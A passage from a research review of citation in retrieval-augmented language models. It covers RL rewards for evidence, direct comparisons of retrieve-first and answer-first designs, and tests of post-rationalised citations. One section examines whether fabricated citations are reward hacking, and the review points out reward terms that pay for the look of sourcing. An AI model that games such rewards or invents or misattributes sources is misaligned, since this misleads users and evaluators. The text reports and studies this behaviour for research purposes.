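Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added a reward for evidence in a method called C-GRPO. They trained on artificial questions that link several facts together. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with blanks for whatever the agent has to find. IRCoT's question about the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured would give two facts: company X built Lost Gravity, and company X is based in country Y. A fact counts if it passes three checks:

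1. The final response names everything the fact refers to, here Mack Rides and, for the second fact, Germany.
2. The cited pages support the fact.
3. The fact connects to the final answer, either directly or through other supported facts. If the pages confirm only that Mack Rides built Lost Gravity, that fact earns nothing, because no supported fact connects the company to Germany.

Let E be the share of facts that pass and E_max the highest share in the group. The reward is:

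R = 0.7 · C + 0.3 · C · E / E_max

C is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a wrong answer gets no reward however well it is cited. Suppose three of four attempts are correct, with evidence shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Their rewards are 1, 0.85 and 0.7, which give advantages of 0.82, 0.48 and 0.14, while the wrong attempt gets −1.44. Plain GRPO would give each correct attempt an advantage of 0.5. When all the attempts are correct, plain GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, but C-GRPO can still favour the ones with better evidence.

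The next table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over four search benchmarks. The agents trained with up to 64,000 tokens of context and were tested with limits of 64,000 and 128,000.

| Model and context in the test | Before reinforcement learning | Plain GRPO | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 64,000 tokens | 22.8 | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens | 30.3 | 28.7 | 36.6 |
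| 30 billion parameters, 64,000 tokens | 29.3 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| 30 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens | 37.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

With the longer context, plain GRPO left both agents slightly worse than before. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, such as settling on an answer that fits only the last few facts in the question.

The citation counts fit this explanation. On questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents answered correctly, the average number of pages cited was 3.8 before reinforcement learning, 3.5 after plain GRPO and 4.3 after C-GRPO. The number of facts that passed all three checks fell from 4.5 to 4.0 with plain GRPO and rose from 4.5 to 5.2 with C-GRPO. Each question had about ten facts, so even the best agent documented only about half of its reasoning.

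The agent's performance depended heavily on the details of the reward. Without the third check, the 4B agent's average with the longer context fell from 36.6 to 31.9, because it had learned to find things that matched single facts but were unconnected to its answer. When wrong answers also earned evidence rewards, the average fell to 27.1, below that of plain GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, so an agent can't raise its score by citing everything.

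In a small check, the judge model agreed with people on 95.1% of 164 decisions about whether facts passed. However, it compares each fact with all the cited pages together, so an agent could attach every citation to the wrong statement and still get the full evidence reward.

### Rewards for whole reports

A long report has no single correct answer, so Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, score it against a checklist. Their system starts with a topic, splits it into narrower questions and retrieves documents for each. From the results, a language model writes a research question together with the criteria for a good report on it. The full reward is:

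R = 0.5 · R_checklist + 0.2 · R_format + 0.2 · R_citation + 0.1 · R_search

R_format checks for things like a properly marked answer and the presence of citations. R_search increases with each use of a search tool, up to six. The citation reward, which builds on that of an earlier agent called DR Tulu, has two parts:

R_citation = 0.6 · F1 + 0.4 · Q · (0.7 + 0.1 · d + 0.2 · n)

F1 is the average of the claims' citation F1 scores. A judge model gives a cited claim a recall of 1, 0.5 or 0, and it gives an uncited claim 0 only if the claim needed a source. Unlike ALCE's formula, this doesn't penalise uncited summaries and transitions. The judge is fairly lenient because its instructions allow it to rate a claim "fully supported" when the source backs most of it.

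The second part concerns form. Q falls if citations point to sources the agent never retrieved, or if the cited text is too short to be meaningful. The number d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the report, and n rises with the number of different sources, up to six.

This second part is flawed because none of its terms depends on whether the sources support the claims. A report with six real, evenly spread sources that support none of its claims would score 0 on F1 but still get a citation reward of 0.4. That adds 0.08 to the total reward, out of a possible 0.2 for citations.

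The formula also gives an agent no reason to leave an unsupported claim uncited. A factual claim has an F1 of 0 whether it has no citation or an irrelevant one, but the irrelevant citation can raise n. The scheme of Huang and colleagues instead deducts 0.2 for a useless citation.

On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's citation precision from 83.9 to 91.5 and its recall from 61.4 to 72.2. DR Tulu scored 88.6 and 73.7. The two agents had almost the same average over three benchmarks (68.3 and 68.2), but DeepRubric's reinforcement learning took 750 GPU-hours and DR Tulu's took 9,700. Zhu and colleagues used the same reward formula in all their ablations, so there is no evidence about how much the citation reward contributed or whether the bonuses for form did any harm.

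The DeepRubric paper tested whether the checklists could detect false statements. It changed three to five facts, such as a name or a date, in each of 750 reports and scored the original and altered versions. The original scored higher in 93.9% of cases with DeepRubric's checklists and in 86.8% with checklists written from the question and a single search.

A different team, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, trained on DeepRubric's questions with another set of weights:

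R = 0.70 · R_checklist + 0.05 · R_format + 0.05 · R_search + 0.15 · R_citation + 0.05 · R_length

R_citation = 0.4 · R_ID + 0.6 · R_support

R_ID is the share of citations that point to evidence the agent actually retrieved. R_support is the average over claims of the harmonic mean of two scores. The first score is how well the cited sources support the claim together, and the second is the share of them that support it alone. If two sources fully support a claim together but only one does so alone, the claim scores 2 · 1 · 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. A claim that needs both sources could score 0 if the judge finds neither supports it alone, although ALCE would give both citations full credit.

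Dr.Credit's main addition is a reward for each step of the research. When the agent opens a page, a judge model compares it with the evidence already found for each item on the checklist. The page earns 0.5 for strong new evidence, 0.2 for partial new evidence and 0 for repeated evidence, up to a total of 1. The search that led to the page gets the same credit. If the agent never opens a page, its search snippet can still earn 0.1 for each checklist item it supports.

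Training normalises these credits across the group and adds them to the ordinary GRPO advantage. A useful search can then get a positive signal even if the agent later writes a poor report.

This agent averaged 61.7 over four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for plain GRPO with the same outcome reward, starting model and training data. When the judge ignored earlier evidence, so that repeated facts could earn credit again, the average over three of the benchmarks fell by three points. Training was also 15% faster despite the extra judging, partly because the agent learned to finish in fewer steps. Both agents had the same citation reward and no benchmark measures citations separately, so the gain shows better research but not necessarily better citing.

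### Finding a source for a finished passage

Reinforcement learning can also train the search in post-hoc citation. In *ATTRICITE*, Qwen3-4B has to recover the paper that a passage originally cited, using five actions to search an index of papers, inspect results or choose a paper. The reward is 1 if it chooses the original paper and 0 otherwise.

Training used only 350 passages from 2024, with eight attempts at each passage in a group. These are the results on 299 passages from 2025, whose cited papers did not appear in the 2024 data:

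| Model | Original paper found (%) |
|---|---|
| Top result for one fixed query | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 49.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.7 |
| ATTRICITE | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0 |

Most of the gain came from better searching. The original paper appeared in the search results for 58.6% of passages before training and 68.1% after. When it appeared, the model chose it 84.2% of the time before training and 87.7% after. The model also improved on biomedical passages, from 42.9% to 54.1%, although all its training passages came from computer science.

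The researchers did not compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on successful searches, so it may not have been necessary. The test also leaves out papers that simple searches based on the passage couldn't find, which makes it easier than real citation work.

The model can choose only papers that its search has returned, so it can't invent one. But it gets a reward of 0 for choosing a good alternative to the original citation.

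### When a reward favours the look of sourcing

The research agents above earn little or nothing for citing a source they never retrieved. Without this check, a model could learn to invent references if raters prefer answers with more references but never look them up. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure.

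Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in models that cite from memory, and registered the predictions and analyses before querying any model. The study covers three open models, each as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and after each of three post-training stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage of training.

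The models answered 900 questions on US case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. Using four prompts, the models produced 43,200 answers in total. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

For questions with obscure sources, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after the final stage. The base models' rate was lower partly because they gave citations in only 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the final versions.

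Most of the increase occurred during supervised fine-tuning. DPO added less, and the final stage added nothing. This is evidence against the reward-hacking explanation, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples and has no reward to exploit.

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. In base models, the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. When the prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources, the rate in post-trained models was about 45%, so longer answers don't fully explain the rise.

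Naboulsi later added three more models. The rise in fabrication among post-trained models was almost the same, from 35.2% to 74.9%. One new model, Qwen2.5-72B, was an exception to the pattern for base models because its base version fabricated more when asked for citations, going from 47.8% to 71.7%.

One of Naboulsi's main predictions was that if models had learned to fabricate citations because fabrication is rewarded, post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure sources, where a real citation exists but the model probably can't recall it. The increase was no larger for obscure sources than for well-known ones. The first set of models was too small to settle the question, but the larger set did not support the prediction either.

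Naboulsi also tested whether a judge that doesn't check whether sources exist would prefer the post-trained answers. The judge was a simple preference model that used only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author and journal names were. After training on answers from one model family, it preferred the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs from another family.

Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the figure dropped to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. So the test shows that a judge who counts sources would favour the models that fabricate more. It doesn't show that convincing-looking details would fool such a judge, or that the rewards used to train these models worked this way.

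Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that tries to supply sources it can't remember will make some up, even if no reward favoured fabrication. The experiments can't separate the two explanations because they compare finished models and never change the reward.

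The fabrication rates are also approximate. In a check of 150 citations, the automatic process caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the citations it labelled as fabricated really were. Naboulsi alone did the hand labelling. The judge model also became more likely to label citations as fabricated partway through the study, though with no sign that this affected some training stages more than others.

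Commercial models have the same problem when they cite from memory. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten of them for references in four fields and, depending on the model, couldn't match 11.4% to 56.8% of the citations to real publications. Newer versions weren't consistently better or worse. The unmatched share fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

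When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, a search found no formal citations in 3,030 responses. That search used stricter rules than the one for requested citations, so it may have missed informal mentions. Still, the result agrees with Naboulsi's finding that the request matters a great deal, and instruction-following could explain it just as well as reward hacking.

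To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with different rewards. They could reward one copy for every citation and another only for citations that exist and support the claim. If the first copy fabricated much more when asked for sources, the reward would be the likely cause. Researchers could run a similar test on systems with retrieval by training one agent with the bonuses for number and spread in DeepRubric's formula and one without them, then checking how many of each agent's citations support the claims.

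## What direct comparisons of the two orders show

Scores from separate papers can't show whether it is better to retrieve before answering or after, because the models, collections and metrics all differ. Several studies have therefore run both orders on the same questions. Their results conflict, and most of the studies changed something else along with the order.

### A small trained reader against a very large model's memory

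Bohnet and colleagues compared the orders on short factual questions from Natural Questions, and people judged 1,000 answers from each system. These are the systems with the highest AIS score for each design:

| System | Exact match | AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves passages, then answers | 41.1 | 65.5 |
| Answers, then retrieves passages | 49.5 | 55.6 |
| Answers and names a Wikipedia page from memory | 50.1 | 46.0 |

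The retrieve-first system that read 50 passages and could cite any of them beat the best post-hoc system on both measures, with an exact match of 53.3 and an AIS of 63.3. The apparent trade-off between better citations from retrieving first and more correct answers from memory comes mostly from choosing the retrieve-first system with the highest AIS for the comparison.

But the two systems used very different models. The retrieve-first reader had 3 billion parameters and was trained on all the training questions, while the post-hoc system prompted the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with 64 examples. Training on similar questions surely helped the small reader, but PaLM had far more knowledge. Bohnet and colleagues didn't test PaLM with retrieved passages in its prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order from that of the model.

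Matching the systems by search method gives a more complicated picture. In this table, the post-hoc systems all use examples similar to the question:

| Search | Passages | AIS, retrieving first | AIS, answering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 | 26.0 | 47.8 |
| BM25 | 50 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GTR (dense) | 1 | 65.5 | 49.4 |
| GTR (dense) | 50 | 63.3 | 55.6 |

With keyword search, answering first did as well as retrieving first or much better, probably because PaLM's answer supplied search terms that the question lacked. With dense search, retrieving first scored 16 points higher with one passage and 8 points higher with 50. Some of that lead may be because Bohnet and colleagues had trained the dense retriever, GTR, on these questions. They also describe a reranker for their best retrieve-first system but mention none for the answer-first systems.

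The gap between the best systems grew from 9.9 points to 12.4 when the citation was chosen with the entailment model, probably because many of PaLM's answers had no supporting passage among the 50.

The system that named its source from memory was also a fine-tuned version of PaLM. Its answers were about as accurate as the post-hoc system's, but its AIS, 46.0, was almost 10 points lower. BM25 looks for a paragraph only on the page the model names, so it can't correct a wrong choice of page. The system's AIS was still close to the 48.6 of the least resource-intensive post-hoc system, which used BM25 and random examples.

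### The same model with and without passages

For ALCE, Gao, Yen and colleagues used ChatGPT in both orders. In one, it read five passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered from memory, and a retriever then attached one passage to each sentence. Each cell below gives the score with passages, then the score from memory:

| Questions | Expected answers found in the five passages | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
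|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous facts) | 56.8% | 40.4 / 38.3 | 73.6 / 26.7 | 72.5 / 26.7 |
| QAMPARI (lists) | 31.6% | 20.8 / 32.9 | 20.5 / 10.0 | 20.9 / 10.0 |
| ELI5 (how and why) | 9.6% | 12.0 / 18.6 | 51.1 / 15.5 | 50.0 / 15.5 |

Gao, Yen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers from memory were better than its answers from retrieved passages on QAMPARI and ELI5 and only slightly worse on ASQA, but their citations were far worse on all three. Irrelevant passages sometimes distracted the model. The answers from memory were often correct but too different from any retrieved passage to be matched to one.

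The second column suggests that search quality also contributed to the difference in correctness. Answering from memory had a clear advantage where the search mostly failed, but none where it worked fairly well. With ideal passages in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 48.9 on ASQA and 21.3 on ELI5, both higher than from memory.

Length may also have favoured the answers written from memory. On ASQA, they averaged 61 words, against 40 for those written from passages, so they had more room to include the expected items.

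ALCE's answer-first system was also weak. It looked for matches only among 100 passages retrieved with the question, and it couldn't attach two passages to a sentence that needed both or edit a sentence that had no support. The low citation scores therefore don't show how well a system like RARR or FIDES would do on these questions.

Another experiment in the same paper helps explain the gap. Gao, Yen and colleagues trained a small Fusion-in-Decoder model to answer ASQA questions from retrieved passages, then added citations with the same matching step. Citation recall was 58.1, more than twice the 26.7 for ChatGPT's answers from memory, although the small model scored much lower on correctness (28.4). On ELI5, recall was 39.3, against 15.5 for ChatGPT. The models differ, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that adding citations late did less harm than writing without evidence. A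 draft written from passages repeats their facts and some of their wording, which makes it much easier to cite afterwards.

Djeddal and colleagues made a similar comparison using one 3-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, and the same search system for both orders. They used two passages per question when retrieving first and one passage per sentence of the answer when answering first. The questions came from HAGRID, a dataset of open-ended queries with human-checked answers.

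| Measure | Retrieving first | Answering first |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| Citation precision | 57.9 | 26.7 |
| Share of cited passages that are on the reference list | 36.2 | 45.5 |
| Similarity to the reference answer (BLEU, based on shared word sequences) | 18.4 | 11.1 |

Answering first did better on the third measure, which checks only whether a cited passage is among those listed for the question. A small model can write a false sentence about the right topic, and a search with that sentence can find a listed passage that doesn't support it. This would explain why a larger share of the system's citations were on the list even though its sentences had less support.

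The retrieve-first system also often failed to cite supporting passages it had already retrieved. At least one passage in the prompt supported 79% of its sentences, but a cited passage supported only 42%. Matching the finished sentences to the same passages could fix many of the faulty citations without another search.

The automatic scores are less reliable on HAGRID than on Natural Questions. They had a correlation of only about 0.36 with human judgments of support on HAGRID's reference answers. The BLEU score is also biased towards retrieving first, because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference answers from relevant passages.

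### One long document

Buchmann and colleagues tested five models on six tasks, each with a single long document as the source. The model read the whole document before answering both when it cited while answering and in the "post-hoc" setup, so these two setups differ in whether the model or a retriever picked the evidence. In a third setup, the model read only what the retriever had selected using the question or claim.

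The scores below measure the quality of the evidence, averaged over the six tasks:

| Model | Reads everything and cites while answering | Reads everything, then a retriever adds citations | Reads only retrieved parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 68.3 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 46.2 | 44.5 |
| LongChat-7B | 10.5 | 40.5 | 36.3 |

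GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose better evidence than the retriever, while the two small prompted models chose much worse evidence. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Flan-T5-XL, which is smaller than Mistral, had the best score of all after training on these tasks. Citing while answering did little harm to answer quality, which for GPT-4 averaged 55.0 when it cited and 54.8 when the retriever supplied the citations.

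Single tasks account for much of the difference for both GPT-4 and Mistral. GPT-4 scored an average of 13 points higher when it cited sources itself than when a retriever added citations afterward. This lead depends heavily on Evidence Inference, where the model reads a medical paper and chooses a label for the effect of a treatment. GPT-4 scored 64 on this task with its own citations and 24 with the retriever's. A one-word label adds almost nothing to a search query, so the task is unusually hard for post-hoc retrieval. On the other five tasks, the average lead was about 8 points.

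More than half of Mistral's deficit comes from summaries of government reports, where Mistral's own citations scored 0 and the retriever's scored 63. The retriever does well on summaries because their sentences share many words with the document.

The last column shows the strict form of retrieve-then-read. For GPT-4, it did worse than adding citations afterwards and also lowered answer quality to 49.0. For most tasks, the retriever passed on only two paragraphs, which often lacked something the model needed. This is a good reason not to retrieve when the whole source fits in the prompt, but it has little bearing on collections of millions of passages.

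These results come from single runs, and GPT-4 answered at most 100 questions per task. The models are also old. In later tests, Buchmann and Gurevych found much better citing even in small models when one document was enough, so a current small model may depend less on the retriever than Mistral did.

### A study that favours citing afterwards

For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after drafting. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with several methods on four datasets. Their most striking result was on ALCE, where citing after drafting reached 75% coverage, compared with 37% for citing while drafting.

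The 75% figure is for CEG, which searches for evidence for each sentence and rewrites the answer if any sentence fails its check. The 37% figure is for the chain-of-thought method of Ji and colleagues, which cites as it writes. The difference between them therefore reflects CEG's extra searching and checking as well as the timing of its citations.

Not all of the study's "post-hoc" methods answered before retrieving:

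- **RAG:** the system retrieves and reranks passages before it prompts the model, so the model has evidence from the start.
- **CEG:** in its original design, the first draft comes from memory, but any rewrite draws on retrieved passages.
- **Zero-shot:** there is no retrieval at all. The printed prompt also asks for the answer and its citations in a single reply, which makes it hard to see how this differs from citing while writing.
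- **CiteBART:** a model trained to predict the citation for an existing scientific passage, tested on only one dataset.

On FEVER, the statements were fixed in advance, so no post-hoc method wrote an answer there.

The two RAG versions give the fairest comparison, because both retrieve before prompting and use the same model. Correctness here combines citation precision and recall against a list of known sources:

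| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34.0 | 62.0 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 57.7 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 9.3 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 80.2 | 81.4 | 28.2 | 27.2 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 70.2 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 67.1 |

Citing afterwards had higher coverage on every dataset, but its citations were more correct only on ALCE, and by a small margin. On FEVER, citing while writing also had higher precision, 78.1 compared with 71.7. The chain-of-thought method had a precision of 100 there but a coverage of only 27.2. CEG had a precision of 82.7 and a coverage of 74.4.

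It is also unclear what coverage measures. Saxena and colleagues define it as the share of known sources that appear in the response, which is almost the same as their definition of recall, yet CEG's coverage on ALCE was 75% and its recall was 32%. Until someone explains the difference, the coverage scores are weak grounds for choosing a design.

The zero-shot post-hoc method's correctness score of 88.1 on ALCE, obtained without retrieval, also looks like a mistake. It is more than twice the score of any method with retrieval, and the same method scored between 2.9 and 21.2 on the other three datasets.

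Human raters found every claim supported in 78% of answers when citations were added afterwards, compared with 69% for the other order, and found invented citations in 37% compared with 41%. These figures are averages over all the methods and datasets, so they have the same problem as the comparison between CEG and chain-of-thought. The raters also counted a citation as invented if it pointed to a real source outside the reference list.

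### Comparisons from 2026

Wan, Wang and colleagues (*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, 2026) asked models questions about videos and required them to cite the moment in the video or soundtrack that supported each observation. The models either cited while answering or added citations afterwards when prompted again. Both setups used the same video and had no retrieval step, so the study tests only the timing of citations.

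One dataset mostly tests recognition of what happens in a video, and the other requires more reasoning. The score multiplies the share of checkable sentences that have a citation by a citation F1 score. Each cell gives the result of citing while answering, then of citing afterwards:

| Model | Recognition | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.7 → 65.2 | 41.8 → 36.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.4 → 69.2 | 56.9 → 44.1 |
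| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1 → 60.8 | 41.5 → 38.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 31.3 → 56.3 | 4.8 → 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 25.5 → 69.4 | 17.5 → 42.3 |
| Molmo2 | 39.7 → 33.2 | 19.3 → 11.4 |

Adding citations after answering helped seven of the eight models in the study on recognition. For Gemini 3 Pro, nearly all of the gain came from citing more sentences. The share of sentences with a citation rose from 78% to 97%, while the F1 score rose only from 64.9 to 67.1.

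On reasoning tasks, citing afterwards helped the Qwen models and hurt the others. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 score fell from 67.3 to 43.7. Wan and colleagues examined the outputs and found that citing afterwards tended to attach abstract reasoning to more or less random moments in the video. It still helped the Qwen models because they had so much trouble citing while they answered. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, for example, often failed to write valid timestamps.

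Citing while answering sometimes changed the answers too. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 70.0% on recognition and rose from 85.3% to 86.0% on reasoning. With about 100 questions per dataset, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested text questions with smaller models. They prompted Gemma-3-12B to quote its evidence as it wrote, and compared this with a baseline in which Gemma answered first and a search then found a supporting sentence for each sentence of the answer. On ASQA, the answer-first baseline had an F1 score of 93.7 for citing the right documents, against 18.2 for quoting while writing. The scores were 82.5 and 42.2 on ExpertQA, and 47.4 and 36.6 on BioASQ's biomedical questions.

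This result is much less impressive than it looks. The search covered only the documents supplied with each question, an average of 1.6 on ASQA, so it had little chance of picking a wrong one. The baseline also cited something for every sentence, while the prompted model often gave no citation. On ASQA, the baseline scored lower for similarity of meaning between the claim and the cited text, at 42.9 against 63.6, although writing a claim and its quotation together probably inflates the second figure. Yeginbergen and colleagues don't report how often the baseline's answers were correct.

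(Their own "posthoc" method is something else again. The model quotes a document as it writes, and a program then replaces inexact quotations with the closest matching text.)

Neither study tests a frontier model that answers from memory and then searches a large collection. Results for that design still come mainly from PaLM and ChatGPT, which recall fewer facts than newer models.

### Why the results disagree

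The studies make two different comparisons. Bohnet, Djeddal and the main ALCE experiment compare models that had evidence before writing with models that didn't. Buchmann, Wan and the RAG versions in Saxena's study give the model evidence in every condition and vary how or when it cites.

Retrieving evidence before answering usually produced better-supported text. A model that answers from memory may make claims the collection doesn't contain, or word a claim so differently from the source that the search misses it. Unless someone edits the answer, its unsupported sentences remain, however good the search. The exception was keyword search on short questions, where PaLM's answer made up for a poor query.

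When the model has evidence in both orders, which order does better depends on how well the model can cite, so the result can reverse from one model to another even on the same documents. GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Flan-T5 chose evidence better than a retriever did, while Mistral and LongChat did worse.

The result also depends on which metric a study emphasises. A separate citation step usually attaches a citation to every sentence, which raises coverage. But it lowers precision, because sentences with no good source, such as steps of reasoning, get wrong citations. Citing afterwards therefore tends to do better in studies that emphasise coverage, and citing while writing tends to do better in those that emphasise support.

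A better experiment would run one current model in three ways on the same large collection. In the first, the model would read passages and cite them as it writes. In the second, it would read the same passages but add citations in a later step. In the third, it would answer from memory and then search for passages to cite. Comparing the first two would show the effect of citing late, and comparing the last two would show the effect of reading evidence before writing. Adding an editor to the third would show how much of the difference editing can repair.

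### When to use each order

Answering first isn't necessarily slow. The simplest versions of both orders need one search and one model call, and the answer-first prompt is shorter because it contains no passages. The system could also show the draft while it searches, if readers can tolerate text that might change. Most of the delay comes from searching for every fact, checking it and editing the draft. RARR, for example, took almost a minute per answer in Yan, Wang and colleagues' tests.

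Citing while writing needs only one pass. Adding citations in a separate step takes more computation but, as *C²-Cite* notes, can work with models that weren't trained to cite. In Saxena's RAG comparison, citing afterwards took 9.1 seconds on ALCE and citing while writing took 6.5. On the scientific papers the times were 10.1 and 4.1 seconds, and on the other two datasets they were nearly equal.

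The extra step can also shorten the list of sources. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system that writes from retrieved documents and then reports only those that support the answer. Without that last step, the answers were just as good, but the average number of documents reported rose from 2.3 to 5.0. The count alone doesn't show that the system kept the right documents.

Commercial systems mostly cite while writing or select passages before they write, according to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). The paper warns that a later citation step can let errors through if it accepts an unsupported claim.

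The table separates the order of retrieval from the timing of citations, since the evidence for each is different:

| Condition | Better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A search with the question usually finds the evidence | Retrieve before answering | AIS of 63.3 against 55.6 with dense search and 50 passages |
| Only keyword search is available, and a large model knows the subject | Retrieve after answering | AIS of 47.8 against 26.0 with one passage, but a tie with 50 |
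| The search mostly fails, and a correct answer matters more than its citations | Answer from memory, then look for sources | Correctness of 18.6 against 12.0 on ELI5, but citation recall of 15.5 against 51.1 |
| The budget allows only a small model | Retrieve before answering | A 3-billion-parameter reader beat PaLM on AIS, though it needed training questions |
| The text already exists | Retrieve afterwards, and edit if necessary | There is no earlier point at which to search |
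| The whole source fits in the prompt, and the model cites well | Read everything and cite while writing | Evidence score of 60.3 against 47.2 for GPT-4 |
| The whole source fits in the prompt, and the model cites badly | Read everything and add citations afterwards | Evidence score of 46.2 against 26.3 for Mistral |
| Every observation needs a source | Read first, then add citations in a separate step | Gemini 3 Pro cited 97% of checkable sentences, against 78% |
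| The answer contains a lot of reasoning, and the model cites well | Read first and cite while writing | Citation F1 of 67.3 against 43.7 for Gemini 3 Pro |
| The finished answer has to arrive quickly | Retrieve first and cite while writing | One search and one model call, with no checking afterwards |
| Errors are costly, and some delay is acceptable | Retrieve first, then check and correct the draft | Combines evidence before writing with a second check, at the cost of more model calls |

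## Whether a citation shows what the answer was based on

Nearly all the citation scores in these comparisons measure whether the cited passage supports the claim, which it can do without having affected the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper with the Berlin example, calls it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite. Under the paper's full definition, a citation is faithful only if the passage both supports the claim and influenced it.

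Citations in answer-first systems are unfaithful by design, because the system retrieves the passage after the model has written the claim. The same is true of systems that read passages, write a draft without citations and then run a new search for sources, since that search isn't limited to the passages the model relied on. Claims edited after retrieval are an exception. For example, when RARR corrected the date of the Indian pay commission's report, it based the new date on the retrieved snippet.

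A retrieve-first model that cites as it writes can produce faithful citations, but this isn't guaranteed. It can still answer from what it learned in training, and for well-known facts it often doesn't need the passages.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. The test, on Natural Questions, has three steps:

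1. The model reads five passages and answers with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens, into a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command R+ named Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added Weathers's name to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that text as well.

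The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question. The figure was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These percentages exclude the roughly one-third of cases in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in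 the prompt.

The first column of results below shows how often this happened with the base model, as a percentage of cited claims. The other columns are for three search agents built from that model.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
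| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

These rates are far below 57%, and the citation format is probably one reason. Command R+ could add the altered passage to a list of good citations, whereas Qwen had to replace the good citation with it.

Khan and Bhuyan found that about one citation in seven on NQ and HAGRID moves when someone plants the right words. They conclude that the same share of citations on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, which is a broader claim than their result supports. Nobody plants words in ordinary use, so the everyday share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

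### The control without planting

Changing a prompt can change the citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main test, the subtracted rate must be zero. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and because the model always picks its most probable next token, it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for the claim. A variant that swaps in a passage from another question did need a control run, because the swap itself might prompt the model to cite the passage. This happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

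The control makes the biggest difference for passages that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer. The researchers picked these passages because the model had cited them, so if any citation of the passage counts, the rate without planting is 100%. The base model's rate of 79% to 90% with planting is therefore not evidence that planting caused the citations. When only citations for the claim in question count, planting moved 11% to 20% of them.

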